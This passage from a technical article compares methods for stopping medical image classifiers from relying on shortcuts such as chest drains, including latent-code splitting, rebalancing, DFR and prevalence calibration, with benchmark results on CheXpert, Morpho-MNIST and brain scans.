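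The split makes a much clearer difference to what the code contains. After rebalancing alone, the shortcut can still be read from the task code 67% to 84% of the time, and adding distance correlation reduces this to between 52% and 55%. A readable shortcut need not affect the diagnosis. The rebalanced MMD model on Morpho-MNIST has an AUROC of 97% even though thickness is almost perfectly readable, because its final classifier learned not to use thickness.

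The benefit also depends on how strong the correlation is. On Morpho-MNIST, no method gained much over ERM until the match exceeded 85%. Most gained 5 to 10 points at 95%, and the best gained 25 to 30 at 98%. On CheXpert, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

### Cheaper uses of the same labels

Rebalancing the training data needs the same labels as splitting the latent code, but no new loss. Fay and colleagues object that rebalancing more than tripled their training set, but in the benchmark it took about as long as ERM or less, while MINE took at least eight times as long. Their results also favour the split less than Fay and colleagues suggest. On the brain scans, the split scored slightly higher than rebalancing when the correlations were reversed (82.8% against 81.9%), but lower on balanced data (82.6% against 87.3%).

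DFR needs even fewer shortcut labels. It refits only the network's last layer on a small balanced set, and only that set needs shortcut labels.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) corrects the network's output without changing even its last layer. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. In training, 75% of positive images show a drain and 75% of negative images don't. An ordinary network therefore learns a prior of 75% for images with a drain and 25% for the rest. Dividing the odds by 3 for images with a drain and multiplying them by 3 for the others moves both priors to 50%. A score of 60% with a drain becomes 33%, and a score of 40% without one becomes 67%, which reverses their order. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group on weighted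 validation images.

On CheXpert they tested the hard comparison, between collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy lungs with one. The correction raised an ordinary network's AUROC on this comparison from 0.23 to 0.73, but lowered it from nearly 1 to 0.73 on the easy comparison, between collapsed lungs with a drain and healthy lungs without one. The harmonic mean of the two was 0.73, compared with 0.68 for CDAN, which uses an adversarial penalty, and 0.56 for DFR. The test set has only 25 images for each combination of disease and drain, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.07, so the lead over CDAN may be chance. The improvement over the uncorrected network on the hard comparison is too large to be chance, and it shows that the network had learned signs of the disease and was mostly combining them with the wrong prior. With a frozen pretrained network, the correction went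 too far, giving an AUROC of 0.89 on the hard comparison and 0.73 on the easy one.

This correction can't change the order of patients within a group, so it only helps if the network has already learned something about the disease. Unlike a split, rebalancing or DFR, it also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

A split is therefore most worthwhile when the code has to be free of the shortcut, for example because others will train classifiers on it with their own biased data. Distance correlation with rebalancing then takes only a few extra minutes at the benchmark's scale. For a single diagnosis, rebalancing is the sensible first choice, and a split is worth trying if rebalancing gives unstable results under a very strong correlation, as it did on OCT.

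Removing the correlation makes predictions worse if it will persist where the model is used. In the 2024 comparison, MINE lowered the AUROC from 98.5% to 93.8% on X-rays with the same correlation as the training data. A split also protects only against labelled shortcuts. When Fay and colleagues applied the original single-shortcut method to brain scans with two shortcuts, separating one at a time, its average accuracy was 45.7% with the correlations reversed, which is below chance.
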